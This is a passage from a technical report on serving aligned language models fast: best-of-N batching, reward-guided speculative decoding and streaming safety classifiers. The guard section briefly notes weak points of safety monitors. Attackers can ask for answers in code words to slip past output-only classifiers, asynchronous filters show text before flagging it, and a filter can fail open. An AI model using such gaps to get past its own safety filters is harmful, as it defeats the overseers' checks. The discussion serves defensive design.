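Suppose the best answer so far is at the 90th percentile, so u = 0.9, and the server could draw eight more candidates. The expected improvement is 0.889 − 0.900 + 0.043, or about 0.032. With penalties of 0.001 per candidate and 0.004 per second, a batch expected to take 5 s has a total penalty of 0.008 + 0.020 = 0.028, so it is worth drawing. For a 10 s batch, the penalty is 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048, which exceeds the expected improvement. The longest expected time at which eight candidates are still worth drawing is just under 6 s.

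A slow first batch therefore lowers the standard for accepting the best answer. With eight more candidates and the same prices, the server would accept an answer above the 90.7th percentile if the next batch is expected to take 5 s, or above the 87.4th if it is expected to take 10 s.

The rule also determines the best batch size. If larger batches took no longer, the best size in this example would be 27 candidates, which would raise the net gain of a 5 s batch from 0.004 to 0.019. A 10 s batch would still fall just short of being worth drawing.

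### Estimating the percentile

The true value of u depends on every answer the model might give, but the server has seen only one batch. Jacobson and colleagues first estimate u by fitting a curve to the higher rewards, as Kalayci and colleagues do. Putting that estimate straight into the formula makes the server stop too often, because the estimate tends to be too high and because a single value leaves out the uncertainty about u, which increases the average improvement. For example, if u is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, eight more candidates improve the percentile by 0.052 on average, compared with 0.032 if u is exactly 0.9.

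To correct for both problems, the researchers trained a set of decision trees on other prompts for which they had many scored answers. The trees predict a range of likely values for u, and the software averages the expected improvement over that range. With batches of ten, the uncorrected estimate of the improvement was 65% too low on average, and the corrected one was 2% too high.

Percentiles let an operator use the same penalties for extra sampling with every reward model, but they don't show how much the answers differ. If a model gives 40 almost identical answers to a simple factual question, one of them is still at the 60th percentile and another at the 95th. The rule could draw a second batch to move from one to the other, even though the user would see no difference. BEACON and the acceptance rate both account for the size of the difference, so they are better at saving work on easy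 prompts. A team using the two-batch rule could skip the second batch when the rewards in the first are very close together.

### What the simulations found

Jacobson and colleagues tested the rule by simulation, using stored rewards for 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They drew the batch times from a statistical model, without running a server. They compared the rule with a latency-unaware one that always estimates the second batch's time as the average for its size. The table shows how much each rule reduced a combined measure of candidates drawn and time spent waiting, while matching the quality of best-of-40.

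| How batch time depends on batch size | One second costs as much as | Latency-unaware rule | Latency-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference, since waiting is free | 0 candidates | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Not at all | 10 candidates | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Not at all | 100 candidates | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly | 10 candidates | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Partly | 100 candidates | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In proportion | 10 candidates | 10.3% | 14.0% |
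| In proportion | 100 candidates | 9.9% | 28.2% |

The largest saving, 28.2%, requires a high penalty on waiting and batch time that grows in proportion to batch size. Two batches of 20 then take as long as one batch of 40, so splitting the work doesn't add to the wait. The latency-aware rule gains more than the other because it draws extra candidates when the server is fast and stops early when the server is slow.

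When batch time does not depend on batch size, splitting the candidates across several batches is not worthwhile. Batches in that part of the simulation took 5 s on average. If one second of waiting counts as much as generating 100 candidates, best-of-40 in a single batch is equivalent to generating 540 candidates, with waiting accounting for 500 of them. Avoiding half the candidates would reduce that total by less than 4%, while waiting for a second batch would almost double it.

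Jacobson and colleagues expect a typical server to lie between these extremes, and there the latency-aware rule saved only 2.6%. The test conditions also favoured this rule. The standard deviation of batch times was twice their average, and the first batch's time predicted the second's exactly. The advantage over the latency-unaware rule shrank when batch times varied less or the first batch's time was a weaker predictor of the second's.

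These results suggest that an operator should choose the approach based on the server's load. On a quiet server, drawing all the candidates in one batch is simpler and works about as well as the two-batch rule, which is more useful when the server is nearly full.

### What could go wrong on a live server

The simulation relies on several assumptions that real traffic could break:

- **The first batch's time predicts the second's.** A burst of requests between the two batches could make the second much slower than expected.
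- **The operator knows how batch time grows with size.** The simulated rule had the exact relationship, while a real team would have to estimate it from server logs.
- **Few other requests use the rule.** If most did, they would all cut back when the server slowed down and draw more when it recovered, which could make the load swing back and forth.
- **Batch time is unrelated to reward.** Longer answers take more time and may also score differently. This affects the choice of N₁, but not the later decision to draw again.
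- **Live prompts resemble the training prompts.** When the researchers trained the percentile estimate on different models and a different prompt set, its error rose by at most a tenth. They did not run the complete rule that way.

The rule also makes answer quality depend on when the user asks. Jacobson and colleagues note that a service concerned with equal treatment should take this into account.

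In the running example, a chat product's first batch takes about 8.6 s, already far beyond the 2 s limit, and a second batch extends the wait to about 17 s. With 60-token replies, one batch would take about 1.8 s and two about 3.6 s. A penalty for each second of delay makes long waits less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a team with a strict limit should also block any second batch that would probably finish too late.

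Choosing N from the prompt alone avoids the second round. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Huang and others that predicts how accurate each strategy would be on a given prompt, then picks one before generation starts. The method relies on average times measured during training, so it doesn't react to the current load. An operator could make it respond to load by lowering the maximum N whenever the server's step time rises.

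## Using a small draft model to cut the wait

Drawing fewer candidates saves computation, but the large model still needs one pass for every token it writes. A much smaller model can write tokens far faster. Speculative decoding lets a small model draft tokens ahead of the large one without changing the distribution of the large model's answers. Several alignment methods adapt this idea to also raise the reward.

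### How speculative decoding works

Two Google teams developed the method at about the same time. In the version by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, the small model is called the draft model and the large one the target model. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The target model processes all of them in one parallel pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
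3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)), where p is the target model's probability and q is the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target model's probabilities.

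Suppose the draft model gives token A 70% and token B 30%, while the target model gives A 50%, B 40% and C 10%. When the draft model proposes A, the server accepts it five times out of seven, so A appears in the output 50% of the time. The server always accepts B, which adds another 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects the draft and chooses evenly between B and C, which brings B to 40% and C to 10%, so the output probabilities exactly match the target model's.

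The server accepts 80% of drafted tokens in this example. If every token has the same acceptance rate α, independently of the others, then

average tokens per target pass = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, each target pass yields 3.4 tokens on average, and never fewer than one. In the running example, a target pass takes 20 ms. If the draft model needs 4 ms per token, a round takes 36 ms, so TPOT falls from 20 ms to about 10.7 ms and the answer finishes at 4.8 s instead of 8.5 s.

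A poor draft model reduces the speed but not the quality. Leviathan and colleagues tried a simple table of word pairs as the draft model for translation. The server accepted about 20% of its guesses, enough for a calculated speedup of 1.25 times. With proper draft models, they measured speedups of two to three times on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, report speedups of 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They add that the output distribution is unchanged except for hardware rounding errors.

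Best-of-N can use speculative decoding directly. This doesn't change the distribution of the candidates, so it doesn't change the distribution of the selected answer either. In the running example, the wait drops from 8.5 s to 4.8 s plus scoring. However, the target model does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token because it also checks the tokens that the server rejects. The speedup also shrinks as the batch grows.

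### Why a reward complicates the check

The acceptance rule needs the target probability of each token. When the goal is the tilted distribution, no available model can compute that probability.

Even if the draft model is trained on human preferences, the standard acceptance rule still reproduces the unaligned large model's output distribution, so a method that aims for higher reward has to change the rule. Preference training also makes decoding under this rule slower, because the two models disagree more often. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for OPT models with a 6.7-billion-parameter target, preference training of the draft model cut the acceptance rate from 33% to 8%. By the formula above, even a draft of unlimited length would then yield only 1.09 tokens per pass, down from 1.49.

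### Accepting draft text for its reward

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selects draft text by its reward score rather than by how well it matches the large target model. In this method, RSD, the draft model writes one reasoning step, ending at a blank line, and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. The server keeps the step if it scores at least 0.7. Otherwise the target model writes a replacement, which the server keeps without scoring. Raising the threshold improves quality but slows generation, as *Arbitrage* (2025) notes.

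RSD's output mixes text from the two models, and its guarantee is weak. RSD's steps earn at least as much reward on average as the draft model's, provided the target model's steps do too. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) object in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* that RSD could meet this guarantee without improving on the small model.

With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math target model and draft and reward models of 7 billion parameters each, RSD solved 88.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 85.6% for the target model alone, using nearly 4.4 times less arithmetic. However, latency does not fall in direct proportion to arithmetic. On six sets of mathematics and science questions, the same combination averaged 72.7%, compared with 71.8% for the target model alone.

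A reward model may not be necessary for such problems. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) uses the models' uncertainty to decide which draft tokens to reject, and reports higher accuracy than RSD on reasoning benchmarks. But like selection by agreement, the method doesn't let a team specify a preference.

RSD did worse than the large model alone in a test of general instructions. Liao and colleagues used 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, Llama-3.2-1B as the draft model and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring each paragraph. Against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, the draft model won 7.1% of the time, RSD 18.9% and the target model alone 24.5%. The draft model wrote 65% of the tokens without help, which reduced the compute needed. The researchers barely tuned the threshold, so a stricter one might narrow the gap.

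### Correcting the draft towards the tilted distribution

Guided Speculative Inference (GSI), by Geuter and colleagues, aims at the tilted distribution itself. It works on whole reasoning steps:

1. The draft model writes n versions of the next step.
2. The target model calculates the probability of each version in one parallel pass, and the reward model scores each one.
3. The server adjusts each score r to r + β × log(p / q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the whole step.
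4. It picks a version at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(adjusted score / β).
5. If the adjusted score of that version is below 0.5, the server discards all the drafts. The target model then writes n versions, and the server picks one of those by reward.

The correction works because p × exp(r / β) equals q × exp(adjusted score / β). Weighting samples from the draft model by the adjusted score therefore approximates the same distribution as weighting samples from the target model by the reward.

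Suppose β = 0.05, which is equivalent to the paper's setting. Step A has a reward of 0.9, but the target model assigns it a probability 100 times lower than the draft model does. Step B has a reward of 0.8, and both models assign it the same probability. Based on reward alone, the server would pick A 88% of the time. The correction lowers A's score to 0.67, so the server picks B 93% of the time.

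Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the fifth step, the distribution of each reasoning step converges to the tilted one as n grows, but the guarantee is weak for practical values of n. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, their formula requires more than 10¹⁷ drafts to guarantee a KL divergence below 1, while the experiments used at most 256. The true divergence may be far smaller, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments, not the proof.

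Those tests used mathematics and science questions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a separate GPU for each model. The table gives the average time per problem, calculated from the measured time per step and the number of steps. "Draft only" and "target only" mean soft best-of-N applied step by step to the draft model alone or the target model alone.

| Draft and target models | n | Draft only | RSD | GSI | Target only | Time saved by GSI over target only |
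|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B (H100) | 4 | 3.1 s | 3.3 s | 4.6 s | 5.8 s | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B (H100) | 16 | 5.4 s | 6.3 s | 8.2 s | 9.9 s | 17% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B (A100) | 4 | 9.4 s | 11.2 s | 15.0 s | 20.7 s | 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B (A100) | 16 | 26.4 s | 27.8 s | 33.3 s | 45.1 s | 26% |

The 28% saving is relative to a slow method that already draws several candidates per step from the large model, so GSI may not be faster than plain decoding. RSD was faster than GSI because it accepted 95 to 98% of draft steps, compared with 77 to 92% for GSI, but it was less accurate. The reward model took up much of GSI's running time, so Geuter and colleagues suggest using a smaller one or running it at the same time as the target model's check.

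*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) runs the two checks in parallel and selects blocks with an equivalent adjusted score. At first, the large target model writes the candidates for each block. Once a candidate receives a high reward, the draft model takes over. An experiment with Qwen models motivated this order. When the target model's first eight steps had a high reward, the draft model finished the solution correctly almost as often as the target model did, but it almost never succeeded when those steps had a low reward.

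Cemri and colleagues prove that the output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. Their proof assumes an ideal reward model, whose scores reflect the exact average of exp(r / β) over all continuations. It also assumes the number of candidates varies randomly from block to block.

The SPECS paper compares its method with beam search using the target model on three sets of mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, SPECS was about as accurate or better, and it cut the time per problem by 0 to 26%, depending on the problem set and the number of candidates, although the abstract gives a maximum of about 18%. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, SPECS was 4 to 47% slower in all nine settings. The Llama target model wrote 78 to 98% of the steps, which left little for the draft model to speed up.

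Some of the Qwen saving came from shorter solutions rather than faster generation. With four candidates on AMC23, a set of competition problems, total time fell by 19% but time per step fell by only 3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, SPECS with four candidates cut the time from 18.6 s to 9.0 s, but accuracy dropped from 34.2% to 30.8%.

SPECS is also a poor match for chat products. The large model writes every candidate for the first block, so the user waits as long for the first word as with ordinary blockwise selection. The draft model speeds up only later blocks, which already arrive faster than people read.

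### Aligning only the draft model

Li and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on CARDS, take the reward model out of decoding altogether. Their method, Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling (SSS), needs two versions of the small model, one from before preference training, with probabilities q₀, and one from after it, with probabilities q₁. The ratio q₁ / q₀ shows how preference training changed the small model, and SSS applies the same change to the large one:

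desired probability of x = p(x) × q₁(x) / q₀(x)

The preference-trained model writes the draft. Under the new acceptance rule, the server keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x) / q₀(x)), which is the desired probability divided by q₁(x) and capped at 1. If the server rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to q₁(x) × max(0, p(x) / q₀(x) − 1).

For example, suppose the large model gives token A a 60% probability and token B 40%. Preference training has moved the small model from 70% A and 30% B to 40% A and 60% B. SSS then outputs B 66% of the time, up from the large model's original 40%.

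Li and colleagues prove that SSS samples from the tilted distribution if the draft model is perfectly aligned, but the proof also assumes that the desired probabilities add up to one. In the example they add up to 1.14, and scaling them to add up to one would give B 70% instead of 66%. The researchers acknowledge that a team can't easily verify the draft model's alignment, and that a small model aligned for one task may not suit another.

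The tests ran on one L40S GPU, using conversations from HH-RLHF and limiting answers to 128 tokens. A separate reward model rated the answers. Each cell shows the time per answer, with the average reward in brackets.

| Target model | Plain decoding | Standard speculative decoding | SSS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5 s (5.63) | 7.6 s (5.74) | 10.7 s (6.14) | 58.0 s (6.37), N = 10 |
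| OPT-6.7B | 5.5 s (3.21) | 3.1 s (2.00) | 7.8 s (3.88) | 22.7 s (3.28), N = 5 |
| OPT-13B | 9.5 s (3.13) | 14.9 s (3.85) | 13.6 s (4.06) | 69.4 s (3.49), N = 5 |

The paper's speedups of 2.9 to 5.4 times are relative to best-of-N. SSS took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as plain decoding. The GPU seems to have generated the best-of-N candidates one after another, as in the CARDS tests. On a lightly loaded server, decoding ten Llama candidates together would take little more than 6.5 s, so SSS would probably be faster than best-of-10 only on a busy server.

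The reward gains from SSS also call for caution, because at 0.51 to 0.93 points they are no larger than the unexplained differences between two methods that should earn the same average reward. In this single run, standard speculative decoding scored 1.21 points lower than plain decoding on one OPT model and 0.72 higher on the other.

A better implementation could make SSS faster than plain decoding. On Llama-3-8B, SSS needed 86 target passes for 128 tokens, so if drafting took almost no time, the running example's TPOT would fall from 20 to about 13.5 ms. Even standard speculative decoding was slower than plain decoding on this model, although it needed fewer than half as many target passes, which suggests that drafting in the Transformers library is slow.

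### Letting the small model write the opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weak-to-Strong Decoding (WSD), which uses a small aligned model only for the opening of a response. Like AlignBeam, WSD relies on the opening to steer the rest. Song and colleagues found that a large base model predicts well-aligned text poorly at first but much better once it has the first few tokens.

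The draft model, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human preferences. It writes up to 512 tokens, and the large model calculates the probability it assigns to each one. The large model takes over at the first point where the geometric mean of its probabilities for six consecutive tokens reaches 0.8. This procedure does not guarantee any particular output distribution.

The preference results are strong, although the large models tested had no instruction tuning and started from low scores. On AlpacaEval 2, WSD raised Llama-3.1-70B's length-adjusted win rate from 2.5% to 23.7%, while best-of-N reached 5.7%. Much of the improvement probably comes from the small model's own text, since scores rose when stricter settings made that model write more of the answer.

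WSD preserved the large models' abilities in mathematics and programming. Llama-3.1-70B solved 82.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with WSD and 82.3% without it. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 51.8% to 53.1%. Pilot-3B had become worse at both subjects during its preference training.

Song and colleagues timed the methods on 20 AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The table shows the average time per token as a multiple of the time plain decoding takes with the same large model.

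| Method | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-N | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| ARGS | 2.25 | 2.11 | 2.82 |
| CARDS | 3.23 | 3.67 | 2.01 |

WSD therefore adds almost nothing to the total time, and can reduce it because the small model writes faster. Best-of-N seems to add as little time here only because time per token leaves out the wait for complete answers. WSD can also make users wait, though for less time. If Pilot-3B finishes its whole draft before the large model checks it, a 400-token draft at 8 ms per token delays the first word to about 3.7 s. If the server instead checked the draft every 20 tokens and showed the text as soon as it passed, the first words would appear after about 0.7 s.

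### What users see, and what the server has to store

The next table shows each method on the running example, with Llama-3.1-8B as the large model on one H100. It assumes reasoning steps or paragraphs of 60 tokens, four candidates for GSI and SPECS, and 0.1 s for each round of scoring. The draft model is Llama-3.2-1B except in WSD, which uses a 3-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.2-1B occupies 2.3 GiB and needs 32 KiB of cache per token. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and keeps its own cache. Without a draft or reward model, the GPU has room for 292 users.

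| Method | Unit of streaming | First visible text | Extra models | Users that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative decoding | One to five tokens | 0.5 s | Draft | 223 |
| RSD | A paragraph if the server accepts the draft, single tokens if not | 0.8 to 0.9 s | Draft and reward | 85 |
| GSI | A paragraph | 0.9 s, or 2.2 s after a rejection | Draft and reward | 75 |
| SPECS | A block | 1.8 s | Draft and reward | 75 |
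| SSS | A few tokens | 0.5 s | Two small models | 177 |
| WSD | 20 tokens, then single tokens | 0.7 s | Draft | Up to 257 |

RSD starts streaming text quickly even after rejecting a draft, because the server keeps the large model's replacement without scoring it and can send it as the model writes. GSI has to compare several replacements before sending one, so when the first paragraph is rejected, the wait runs just past the chat product's 2 s limit.

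The reward model takes far more memory than the draft model. Liao and colleagues saved memory by merging the weights of their 7-billion-parameter reward model with those of the target model, so that one set of weights does both jobs. Average accuracy on the six sets of questions rose from 66.1% to 66.7%. Both models in that test came from the same family, and merging models that differ more could work less well.

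Some of these methods also need changes to the serving engine. GSI and SPECS need the large model's probabilities for text that another model wrote. Cemri and colleagues found that vLLM turned off prefix caching whenever they requested such probabilities, so they had to modify vLLM's source code to use both. Song and colleagues could not run WSD end to end in vLLM because the code became too complex.

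## Checking text for safety while it streams

Many products use a simpler decode-time intervention than reward-guided search. A safety classifier, or guard, checks the answer and can stop it or replace it with a refusal. The model needs to generate only one candidate answer, so the user's wait depends mainly on when the guard runs and how long each check takes.

### When to check

A service can check the finished answer before showing any of it, hold each block until it passes, or show text at once and check it alongside. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for the total time when the service holds text back. SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter guard that checks an answer in short blocks. For an answer of N tokens in M blocks, a decoding speed of v tokens per second and D seconds per check, the total times are

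check only the finished answer: N / v + D

pause generation for each check: N / v + M × D

check each block while generating the next: N / v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

where Δ = max(0, D − (N / M) / v) is the time by which a check outlasts the generation of a block. In the last case, the server generates into a hidden buffer and the user sees each block once it has passed. The final D remains because the server has nothing left to generate during the last check.

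Answers in Yu and colleagues' test averaged 160 tokens in 16 blocks, and each check took 36 ms. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token block takes 200 ms to generate, which is longer than the check, so Δ is zero. Times in the table are measured from the start of decoding, and the table also includes the option of showing text immediately.

| Schedule | First visible text | Answer complete | What the user sees of a harmful block that the guard catches |
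|---|---|---|---|
| Check the finished answer | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | Nothing |
| Hold each block and pause generation | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | Nothing |
| Hold each block and keep generating | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | Nothing |
| Show text at once and check alongside | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | All of it, and a token or two more |

Checking the finished answer takes the same total time as checking during generation, but the user waits 3 s longer for the first word. The gap is wider in the running example, which has a 0.5 s prefill and 400 tokens. The first word appears after 8.5 s if the service checks the finished answer, and after 0.7 s if it holds and checks the text in ten-token blocks. The 0.7 s wait is within the chat product's 1 s target.

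Few services have a reason to pause generation during safety checks. When a guard sits between an ordinary server and the user, the server by default keeps generating text while the guard checks what it has received. Pausing mainly affects software that requests each block separately, as some blockwise selection methods do.

These times come from a simulation that replays stored answers, so they leave out time spent waiting while the guard checks other answers. A 400-token answer has 40 ten-token blocks. At the 35 answers per second that the example H100 could complete at peak speed, the guard would have to run 1,400 checks per second. Running them one at a time would take 50 s of guard time every second. The guard therefore has to process checks in batches, probably on its own hardware, and a queue there would delay every user's text. The guard can also fall behind a single very fast generator,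 though the effect is milder. At 320 tokens per second, a block takes less time to generate than to check, and the added delay rises from 36 ms to about 0.1 s.

SentGuard ends its "sentences" at commas as well as full stops, so they average only ten tokens. The splitter makes no exception for decimal numbers, web addresses or code, so it can cut a number in half. A long passage without punctuation could stay in the buffer, but a maximum block length would prevent this.

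### What a guard misses in unfinished text

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares two guard models. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete answer and writes out a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds small classifiers to the last layer of a language model and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as it arrives. It flags an answer only after two suspect tokens in a row, so one stray label can't stop the text.

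The streaming version is slightly less accurate. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of harmful answers that the guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On seven sets of English answers, average F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter guard and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4-billion-parameter one. For each test set, Zhao and colleagues counted "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score, so F1 is likely to be somewhat lower in a product that has to use one setting throughout.

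To measure how soon a guard reacts, which F1 doesn't show, annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within that sentence 86% of the time. It was slower on 569 responses that included the model's reasoning, where it caught about 67% within 128 tokens, or 2.6 s in the running example. That delay matters less if the product hides the reasoning.

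Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to cut off a harmless answer. If each of 40 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would stop about 4% of harmless answers. Guards designed for complete text can do much worse. Yu and colleagues tested several guards on StreamSafe, their dataset of answers with visible reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 45% of harmless answers at some point, and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 13%.

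Training on unfinished text helps guards, as it helps reward models. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a public benchmark for safety, within two blocks. Adding partial answers to the training raised this to 89%.

In tests on four public benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 91% of harmful answers within two blocks, compared with 78% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both flagged about 8% of harmless answers. The two blocks are counted from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so the measure mostly rewards quick detection of answers that are harmful from the start.

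A false-alarm rate of 8% would be far too high for most products. If 1% of answers were harmful, a guard that caught all of them would stop 10 harmful answers in every thousand and about 79 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than these benchmarks, which include harmless answers to questions that look dangerous, but a team still has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

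### Predicting where an answer is heading

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a guard to forecast harm. An answer that has promised instructions for a bomb but has not yet given any contains nothing explicitly harmful, so a guard that looks for the first harmful token may let it continue. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates

risk of a partial answer = average harmfulness of its likely continuations

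To create each training target, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each of a partial answer. Qwen3Guard scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the target. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low score even if the original answer later turned harmful, because most ways of continuing it are harmless.

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two guards. The first three rows use the same 813 harmful answers as before, and the last uses harmless answers from XSTest, which resemble replies to dangerous requests.

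| Result | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged later | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard therefore missed fewer harmful answers without stopping more harmless ones, at least at this size. But the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of the harmless answers, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard flagged 4.9%.

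The test includes few of the cases where forecasting should be most useful, because in 91% of the examples the harmful sentence is the first one, which leaves almost no earlier text to forecast from. An answer that turns harmful in its fifth paragraph would be a better test. The test also counts a flag at the end of a sentence as on time, although a service that shows text immediately would already have displayed that sentence.

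Flagging harmful answers earlier can also mean flagging more harmless ones. When Kavumba and colleagues set each target to the most harmful continuation instead of the average, the share of harmful answers flagged on time rose to 95.1%, but the share of harmless answers flagged also rose, to 6.8%.

The guards tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision. Even the slowest fits within the running example's 20 ms per token, so a single user would notice no delay. But it can make only about 105 decisions per second, enough for two users at 50 tokens per second, unless it processes several streams together. SentGuard needs about a tenth as many checks, though each takes longer. Neither paper compares SentGuard with StreamGuard, and the two use different measures of timing.

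### The choices that cloud providers offer

Customers of hosted models usually choose between buffering and asynchronous filtering. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes buffering as the default for its hosted OpenAI models. The service collects some text, filters it, and releases it in a chunk if it passes. With asynchronous filtering, users receive tokens immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, but Microsoft guarantees only that the filter's signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

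That window covers more than half of an answer in the running example. At six characters per word, including the space, 1,000 characters are about 170 words or 220 tokens, which the server generates in 4.3 s. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's result covers 991 characters.

For the asynchronous mode, Microsoft advises customers to redact offending text from the screen when the signal arrives. This can work for a slow reader. If the harmful passage begins at token 100, which appears after 2.5 s, the signal should arrive by about 6.8 s, while someone reading 5 tokens per second would not reach the passage until 20.5 s. But redaction can come too late for a user who skims or listens, as can the replacement of a streamed draft.

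Microsoft recommends the buffered mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous mode, customers had to apply for approval because it might show harmful text, but any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft's commitment to protect customers from copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags as copyrighted only after release.

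Amazon offers a similar choice. By default, its Bedrock service scans each chunk before sending it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks the rest of the answer if a scan finds a problem. Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers, so products that rely on masking must use the slower default.

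Buffering doesn't guarantee that the filter has run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response then includes an error message, and an application with strict rules has to check for that message before showing the text.

Some services vary the delay within an answer or between users. Cisco documents a proxy that by default holds the first 1,024 bytes, then scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. The proxy also holds the model's calls to outside tools until they pass inspection, which is sensible because an action can't be redacted after it is taken. In the running example, the initial hold would delay the first word until about 4.9 s, so a chat product would need a smaller buffer.

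OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that when a user may be violating its policies, the company may delay the stream while it runs additional checks. If the answer fails, the user sees no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays for some requests on those subjects. Ordinary answers stay fast, as they do when a service reranks only risky prompts.

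### How cheap the checks have become

Anthropic's streaming classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, because an attacker can ask the model to answer in code words that look harmless on their own. This took about 50% more compute than the previous system.

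They then reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one that uses about three times as much compute. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the larger one on everything. Suspicious exchanges get a second check rather than an immediate refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier.

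The final version saves more compute by replacing the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. This system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads both prompt and answer, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. These ratios imply that the overhead fell from the original 23.7% to about 1%, but this figure is rough because the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

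The flag rate can't be compared with the 8% on public benchmarks, because Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower range of harms and ran on ordinary traffic. A probe needs access to the model's internal state, so a customer who receives only text from a hosted model can't build one.

### After the stop

A guard that catches a harmful answer leaves the user with a refusal or an unfinished sentence. It doesn't improve an answer that is safe but vague, and it can't rank two safe answers by which one people would prefer. The service has to generate more text to offer a better answer.

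Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, which returns to an earlier point in the answer when the guard flags a passage and steers the model towards a safer continuation. They used a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five retries. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, a judge model rated 85.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers safe, up from 47.5% without CARE. With reasoning turned on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%. Ratings of answer quality also improved in both modes.

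Retries added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 101 with reasoning, which is 1.4 s or 2.0 s at the running example's speed. Ordinary prompts should trigger far fewer retries. Filling a 40-token buffer would delay the first word to about 1.3 s even when no retry is needed. CARE continues with text that passes the guard and does not compare safe alternatives, so a team that wants the best of several safe answers still needs a reward model to rank them.

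## Testing a claimed speedup under realistic load

Papers on faster decoding usually give one figure, such as "twice as fast", and often measure it with a single request on an otherwise idle GPU. A product team needs to know whether the speedup remains on a busy server and whether users see the first words sooner. It can find out by running a load test before committing to a method.

### The procedure

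1. Write down the latency limits and count the hardware. Every version in the test gets the same number of GPUs, including those that run reward models or guards.
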